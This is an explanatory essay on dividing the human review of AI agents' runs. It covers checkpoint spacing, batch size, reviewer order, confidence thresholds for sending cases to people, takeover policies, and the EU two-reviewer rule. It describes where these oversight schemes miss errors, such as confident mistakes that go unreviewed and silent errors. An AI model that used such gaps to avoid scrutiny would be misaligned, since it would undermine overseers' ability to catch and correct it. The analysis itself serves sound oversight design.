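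Short messages could solve Ana and Ben's problem with little extra work, but only if they contain the right fact. Ben can catch the mistake if Ana writes "Warehouse closed 12 to 16 October", but not if she only gives a verdict such as "First half looks fine". Ana can't know that this detail matters more than the 50 others she read, so the shop would do better to ask her for every date, amount and condition than for her concerns. This advice is based on how the task is structured, and the hiring experiment did not test it.

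A message can also arrive too late. In the earlier jacket run, a correct warning would have been useless if it had reached the person with the stop button just after the agent placed the order. If messages are slow, a checkpoint before the order would give them time to arrive.

### Separate discussions and outside opinions

Free discussion can bring out unshared facts and wrong assumptions, but group members also end up thinking alike. One answer is to hold several separate discussions. Navajas, Niella and colleagues tried this with 5,180 people at a live event, as reported in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), the preprint of the 2018 study mentioned in the previous section. Participants had 20 seconds to write down an estimate for each of eight general-knowledge quantities. They then formed groups of five, and each group had one minute per question to agree on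 answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again on their own.

The main analysis covers 280 groups with complete data. Averaging four group answers gave an error 49% smaller than averaging the first estimates of all 1,400 members. When members revised their estimates for questions that nobody had discussed, the error fell by less than 3%, so a second chance to think does not explain the improvement.

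One group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five first estimates, and two groups did no better than ten individuals. Groups became more accurate than individuals when the answers of three groups were averaged. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but pushed different groups further apart, so averaging across groups could cancel more of their errors. Averages of revised individual estimates also had errors 26% smaller when the people came from different groups than when they had talked to one another.

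On this evidence, a shop with five reviewers therefore has little reason to prefer one joint discussion to averaging their separate estimates. If it has 15, three separate discussions look better than either 15 private estimates or one large meeting. The groups got these results with a minute per question, which suggests that even a short exchange is useful, although the study did not compare time limits. The study also concerned numerical estimates, so averaging could work for the size of a refund or the chance that a step is wrong, but not for a choice between "approve" and "stop".

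A group that has agreed on an answer may be slow to accept correction from outside. *The Cost of Collaboration* (Minson and Mueller, 2012) found that pairs gave less weight to other people's estimates than individuals did, and that their greater confidence helped explain the difference. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, 252 people, working alone or in pairs, estimated nine quantities, including some about US geography and commerce. They then saw somebody else's estimates and could revise their own. They started with a $30 bonus in each round and lost $1 for every percentage point of error.

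At first, the pairs were slightly more accurate than the individuals. After the revisions, the difference had disappeared because the individuals made more use of the outside estimates. If the pairs had given other people's input as much weight as the individuals did, their final answers would have been significantly more accurate. In the shop, two reviewers who have convinced each other to approve an order might similarly dismiss a query from the warehouse that either of them would have followed up alone.

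However, pairs that seem stubborn might have good reason to trust their own estimates more than individuals do. In *Groups weight outside information less than individuals do because they should* (2013), Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt responded that a pair's estimate already contains two opinions and an individual's only one, so a pair that hears from one outsider should give its own estimate two-thirds of the weight.

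Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that the pairs' estimates were worth less than two independent opinions. The pairs had talked without first writing down their own answers, and their joint estimates were off by an average of 40.4 percentage points, compared with 34.4 points for the average of two people's separate estimates. To reach the right answer, pairs would have had to give an individual's estimate about 53% of the weight, well above the 33% that the critics recommended.

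The reply is convincing for pairs who talk before they have formed opinions. The critics' argument is stronger when both people commit to an estimate first, because the pair then starts from two separate judgments. A later paper, *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (Minson, Mueller and Larrick, 2017), supports this distinction. It found that discussion significantly harmed accuracy when people had not made independent estimates, because they considered a narrower range of answers. On questions with natural upper and lower limits, discussion after independent estimates was about as accurate as averaging. The paper recommends using discussion to remove very large errors.

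This strengthens the case for having reviewers record their verdicts privately before they talk, which the COMPAS chatroom groups did not do. Recording a verdict takes each reviewer a few seconds at a checkpoint. It would not have helped Ana and Ben, though, because each had a sound opinion of half the run and they needed to exchange facts.

### Questions on the UK government's research agenda

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists several of these problems as research questions for its Alignment Project. They appear in AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda, which deals mainly with people who rate an AI model's outputs so that developers can train the model on their ratings. The model is assumed to know more about the task than the raters do. The agenda asks:

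- whether training improves if developers weight ratings by confidence, either by discounting a person's doubtful ratings or by discounting people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy;
- whether pooling the ratings of several people helps, for example with the methods of Bahrami and colleagues;
- whether raters do better if they can discuss an output before rating it, a question for which AISI cites the work of Navajas and colleagues;
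- whether giving raters more time is worthwhile if they then produce fewer ratings.

A developer who collects thousands of ratings for training can let some of the random errors cancel out, but a reviewer has only one chance to stop an agent's payment in the middle of a run. In a separate part of the agenda that is closer to the reviewer's situation, AISI calls for trials with people who audit suspicious actions by AI systems, and for ways to keep them attentive when nearly everything they see is fine. AISI raises pooling and discussion only for raters, but these trials could also vary what two auditors may tell each other, from only a verdict to a full conversation.

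## How to divide the review of a long run among several people

Suppose the online shop's agent takes 80 steps to restock the warehouse, and two employees have time to read 40 steps each. The shop has to decide how many steps to show a reviewer at once, whether both people should read the same steps, and who should make the final decision. No experiment appears to have compared these arrangements for people overseeing an agent. The evidence consists of arithmetic, mathematical models and tests in which AI models did the reviewing.

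### How many steps one check should cover

An agent can ask for approval of each action or submit several planned actions together. Large batches save time because the reviewer has to take in the goal and background only once per batch. In August 2026, Han, Yan and Zhang tested how batch size affects the accuracy of six AI models acting as reviewers (*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*).

The researchers started with correct plans for customer service at an online retailer and for tasks that involve several apps. In each plan they replaced one action with a wrong one that the software would still carry out, such as exchanging an item for a variant the customer had not asked for. The models judged the wrong and correct versions separately. The action being judged always came last, and the models saw it either alone or with the one, two, four or seven planned actions before it. The table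 shows the results for two of the models on the retail tasks.

| Planned actions per check | Llama 3.3 70B: wrong plans rejected | Llama 3.3 70B: correct plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: wrong plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: correct plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 42% | 99% | 3% |
| 2 | 80% | 19% | 100% | 19% |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 100% | 32% |
| 5 | 92% | 81% | 100% | 74% |
| 8 | 97% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

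Llama rejected more wrong plans as batches grew longer, but this didn't make it a better reviewer, because it also rejected more correct plans. At eight actions it rejected almost everything. The gap between its rejection rates for wrong and correct plans was widest at two actions (60 percentage points) and close to zero at eight. For all six models, on both kinds of work, the gap was widest at one or two actions. It shrank less on the app tasks, where Claude's gap fell from 66 points to 29.

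Most of the rise in false rejections on the retail tasks came from missing information. When an agent submits eight actions at once, none of them has happened yet, so the reviewer may have to judge a refund without knowing what the order lookup before it will return. Han and colleagues repeated the test with Llama and gave it the results of the earlier actions. With eight actions per batch, Llama then rejected 29% of the correct retail plans instead of 94%, although two actions remained the best batch size. On the app tasks, the same information removed only 38% of the rise in false rejections.

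The test may overstate accuracy on long batches, because the error was always in the last position. In a separate test, a smaller model caught every error at the end of an eight-action batch but only 24% of those in fourth position. Other features of the test make long batches look worse than they would be in practice. Llama rejected correct plans written by an agent about a third as often as it rejected the researchers' reference plans, though its false rejections still rose with length. The retail comparison also used only 31 correct plans.

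The study tested models, so its result is only a hypothesis about human reviewers. It seems most likely to apply to people who approve a plan in advance, since they lack the same information the models lacked. But they could ask for the lookup first, which the models in the main test could not do. Someone who reads a finished trace already has the results of every action, so the study gives little reason to split a completed run into pieces of one or two steps.

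Approving every second action would also take a lot of time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when an agent should stop for confirmation. In the best schedule, checkpoints are closer together where the agent is more likely to err, and further apart where confirmations take longer or errors are quick to diagnose and repair.

Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of an error at each step, a check costs €2 of an employee's time, and the shop has to redo every step from the first error onwards at €1 per step. If every check finds any error made since the last one, checking about every 16 steps is cheapest. The best interval falls to about 9 steps if the error rate is 8%, and rises to about 35 if the error rate stays at 2% but a check costs €8. A step that the shop cannot redo, such as a payment to a stranger, needs its own checkpoint regardless of the interval.

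### Reading different steps or the same ones

With 80 steps to review and time for 40 each, the two employees can split the run or both read the same half. Suppose that errors are spread evenly and each person catches 60% of the errors in the steps they read. If they split the run, they catch 60% of all errors. If both read the same 40 steps and their misses are independent, they catch 84% of the errors in those steps but none of the rest, or 42% overall. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they catch 36% overall. Splitting also makes it clear who was responsible for each step, which removes one of the reasons for loafing.

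Having two people read the same steps makes more sense when the shop can tell where errors are concentrated. A second reading helps only if the first reader missed the error, which happens 40% of the time. It is therefore worth more than a first reading of another step only if the step read twice is more than 2.5 times (1/0.4) as likely to contain an error. If the two readers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, that step has to be more than five times as likely to contain one. The same ratios apply to the cost of an error, so a payment could deserve two readers even if the agent rarely gets payments wrong.

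If 20 of the 80 steps involve prices, quantities or payments, and these contain 60% of the errors, each of them is 4.5 times as likely to contain an error as one of the other steps.

| What the two people read | Errors caught, r = 0 | Errors caught, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 different steps each | 60% | 60% |
| The same 40 steps, including the risky 20 | 62% | 53% |
| Both read the risky 20, and each reads 20 different others | 66% | 59% |

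The mixed arrangement does best if the reviewers are independent, although it leaves 20 ordinary steps unread. With a correlation of 0.5, splitting the whole run is slightly better.

Risky steps are harder to find in advance than the example suggests, but their position in the run gives some guidance. Most faults in the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied occurred early, with 37 arising while the agents were taking on or planning the task and another 34 while they were carrying out actions. A person who reads the first 40 of 80 steps would therefore see more than half of the original faults, and the person who reads the rest would mostly see their consequences.

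Splitting a run at its midpoint would also separate many faults from their symptoms. The typical gap between a fault and its symptom was about two-thirds of the run's length, and any gap longer than half the run must cross the midpoint. In at least half of the runs with a measured gap, one reader would therefore have had the fault and the other the symptom. The first reader might still recognise the fault without the symptom, but some errors, such as Ana and Ben's clash between a warehouse closure and a delivery date, can be detected only by someone who has read both halves.

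Suppose a fifth of all errors span the two halves. Splitting the run then catches 48% of errors (60% of the other four-fifths), unless the two people exchange the right facts. Alternatively, both could read all 80 steps at twice the speed. To match the 48%, each would have to catch 28% of errors at that speed if they miss errors independently, or 36% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. If no errors span the two halves, splitting catches 60%, and each fast reader would have to catch 37% to match it, or 48% with the correlation. How much people miss when they read a trace twice as fast is unknown, so the shop would have to test it with planted errors.

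The two employees could also each review the whole run but check different things. One could compare each number the agent used with its source, such as the supplier's current price list, and the other could compare each action with what the manager asked for. Wang and colleagues' annotating model listed both kinds of check among the controls that would have covered most of the failures, although nobody tested them. Each person could skip material irrelevant to their check and still follow the whole run, and the two would be less likely to miss the same error.

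### Who should check last

When one person checks after another, the second can correct errors the first missed but can also spoil work that was right. *Optimal Integration* (Zhong, 2025) models decisions that pass through several such checks. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) summarises the resulting rule for a choice between two options. Each checker's score is the probability of correcting an error divided by the probability of introducing one, and checkers with higher scores should go later.

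The rule follows from simple algebra. Let e be the share of results that are wrong before a check, c the chance that the checker corrects a wrong result, and n the chance that the checker spoils a correct one. After the check, the share of wrong results is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)n.

Suppose 10% of the agent's orders are wrong. Ana corrects 60% of the wrong orders and wrongly changes 2% of the correct ones, for a score of 30. Ben corrects 80% but wrongly changes 8%, for a score of 10.

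| Who checks | Orders still wrong |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.0% |
| Ben alone | 9.2% |
| Ana alone | 5.8% |
| Ana, then Ben | 8.7% |
| Ben, then Ana | 5.5% |

Ana should review last, even though Ben finds more errors. If Ben goes first, Ana can repair some of the orders he spoils. If he goes last, nobody does, and the result is worse than if Ana had worked alone. Putting Ben last leaves more orders wrong than putting Ana last, by n(Ben) × c(Ana) − n(Ana) × c(Ben), or 3.2 percentage points here. This difference doesn't depend on the starting error rate, so Ana should go last however good the agent is.

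The starting error rate does matter for whether to check at all. A check reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × n. Ben's review meets this condition only if the agent gets more than about 9% of orders wrong, and Ana's only if it gets more than about 3% wrong. If the agent gets 1% of orders wrong, Ana's review would raise that share to 2.4%. A reliable agent therefore needs reviewers who rarely change correct work, or reviewers who can only stop an order and ask for a second look. A needless stop takes time, but it does not replace a correct order with a wrong one.

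The calculation treats the two checks as unrelated. If Ana tends to miss the same errors as Ben, the second check corrects fewer of the remaining errors. The order of the checks can also change how people behave. In Zhong's model, people in early layers concentrate on correcting errors, and people in later layers work harder and concentrate on avoiding new ones. Cymek's second inspectors, who could see a colleague's marks, only partly fit this description. They raised fewer false alarms but spent less time searching.

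The rule does not require the last reviewer to be a person. Hadfield and Koh think that final decision makers are likely to be human given current AI, but that further progress could reverse the order. They also ask how much accuracy a company gives up if it insists on a human at the end. The answer depends on scores that few organisations have measured. Records of corrections could supply the first half of the score, but the second half requires somebody to notice when a reviewer changed something that was right.

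### Which runs get a reviewer at all

Most organisations cannot pay two people to read everything, and many cannot pay even one. A common solution is to have the agent state its confidence and to send only the doubtful cases to a person. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much review different agents need under this policy. Each of their 16 agent systems answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

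The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is here the share of cases the organisation accepts without review, a the share of those that are correct, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. For each system, the researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold, then tested it on the other half. To qualify, a system had to show with 95% confidence that at least 76% of final answers would be right.

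| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success at which it still qualifies | 81% | 68% |

The two systems are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more human review because its confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one has the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4. The organisation with Sonnet 5 would need 96 fewer reviews per 1,000 cases, enough to give a second reader to about a third of the cases it still sends to people.

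Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up correct, but no clinician reviewed cases in their study. Their figures imply that reviewers would have to correct roughly 70% to 80% of the wrong answers they received, without spoiling any right ones. In experiments, people who checked agents' work caught 39% to 54% of wrong results. The two systems would still qualify if reviewers corrected roughly 40% to 45% of wrong answers, so the conclusion holds under a less generous assumption, but only narrowly.

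The ten-point gap also depends on the 76% target. Some systems give only a few distinct levels of confidence, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. Qwen 3.7 Plus needed 62% review and MiniMax M3 only 34%, although the two were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was the better guide. Qwen needed more review because its nearest available threshold delivered far more reliability than the target required. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

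Adding reviewers for the doubtful cases does not catch the agent's confident errors. In the Sonnet 5 example, 704 of every 1,000 answers would go unreviewed, and about 114 of those would be wrong. Reviewing a random sample of the confident cases, as some companies already do, would catch few of these errors but would let the team estimate how many there are.

### When to take over and when to hand back

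A confidence threshold is applied once, after the agent has finished, but supervision of a long run can change from step to step. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a supervisor who chooses when to take over from an agent, how much to check while in charge, and when to let the agent continue alone. In the model, human control is more reliable but more expensive, and every handover carries a penalty, which discourages switching back and forth.

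The model assumes that errors cluster because each one raises the rate of further errors, an effect that fades over time. (Statisticians call this a Hawkes process and also use it to model earthquakes and their aftershocks.) For instance, an agent might have an error rate of 1% per step that rises by five percentage points after an error, with the extra risk halving every ten steps. The rate would then be 6% just after an error, 3.5% ten steps later and 2.25% after twenty. If human control is worthwhile whenever the rate is above 3%, the supervisor should take over after the error and hand back control about 13 steps later. If a second error occurred in the meantime, the supervisor would keep control for longer.

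Yan and colleagues checked the assumption against two sets of records. The first covered incorrect statements or actions by an AI model in programming sessions, with 52 such incidents in the 78 sessions they set aside for testing. The second contained 270 failures among 9,017 decisions in agents' runs. In both sets, a statistical model given data on earlier errors predicted later ones modestly better than the same model without that data. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, partly because the error labels for the programming sessions are provisional.

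Errors could cluster because one causes the next, or because some tasks are harder than others. An error is a warning in either case, so the cause hardly matters when a supervisor is deciding whether to take over, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to hand back control. If the effect of an error is temporary, the supervisor can leave after a stretch without errors, but if the task itself is hard, the risk stays high however long the supervisor waits.

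The same reasoning suggests calling in a second reviewer when a step is more than 2.5 times as likely to go wrong as an ordinary step. Above that ratio, a second reading of the step is worth more than a first reading of an ordinary one, provided the two reviewers' errors are independent. With the invented rates above, this applies to the next 17 steps after an error. If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a second reading is worthwhile for only about three steps.

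Yan and colleagues trained software to make the supervisor's decisions in simulations. It scored higher than permanent human control or permanent autonomy, but the simulations used the model's assumptions, so they do not show that people would do better with such a policy. The model also assumes that the supervisor learns of each error promptly. If errors are silent, the record looks clean when the agent most needs watching. The researchers acknowledge that delayed detection could let errors build up before anyone takes over, and might make longer supervision worthwhile.

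### A legal duty to have two people check

European law requires at least two reviewers in one narrow area. Article 14(5) of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers high-risk systems for remote biometric identification (point 1(a) of Annex III), such as software that matches faces in camera footage against a database. An organisation that uses such a system may not act or decide on the basis of an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

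In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the requirement is lifted only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, according to the full wording reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX. A police force is therefore not automatically exempt, but the exception covers areas where a wrong match can have some of the most serious consequences.

The requirement does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it starts to apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027. This date reflects the July 2026 changes to the act in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

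The law prescribes duplication with an "either" rule, because one refusal is enough to block the action. The word "separately" seems to require the second person to check the match before signing, but the paragraph does not specify whether that person may see the first one's verdict. That would make copying more likely, but even without copying, both may accept a wrong match because the two faces look alike.

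Article 14(5) also covers only one output, the identification. It does not apply to an agent that handles refunds or restocks a warehouse, however many steps the agent takes. If an agent uses a biometric match as one step in a longer run, two people must confirm the match before the organisation acts on it, but Article 14(5) does not require a second person for the other steps.
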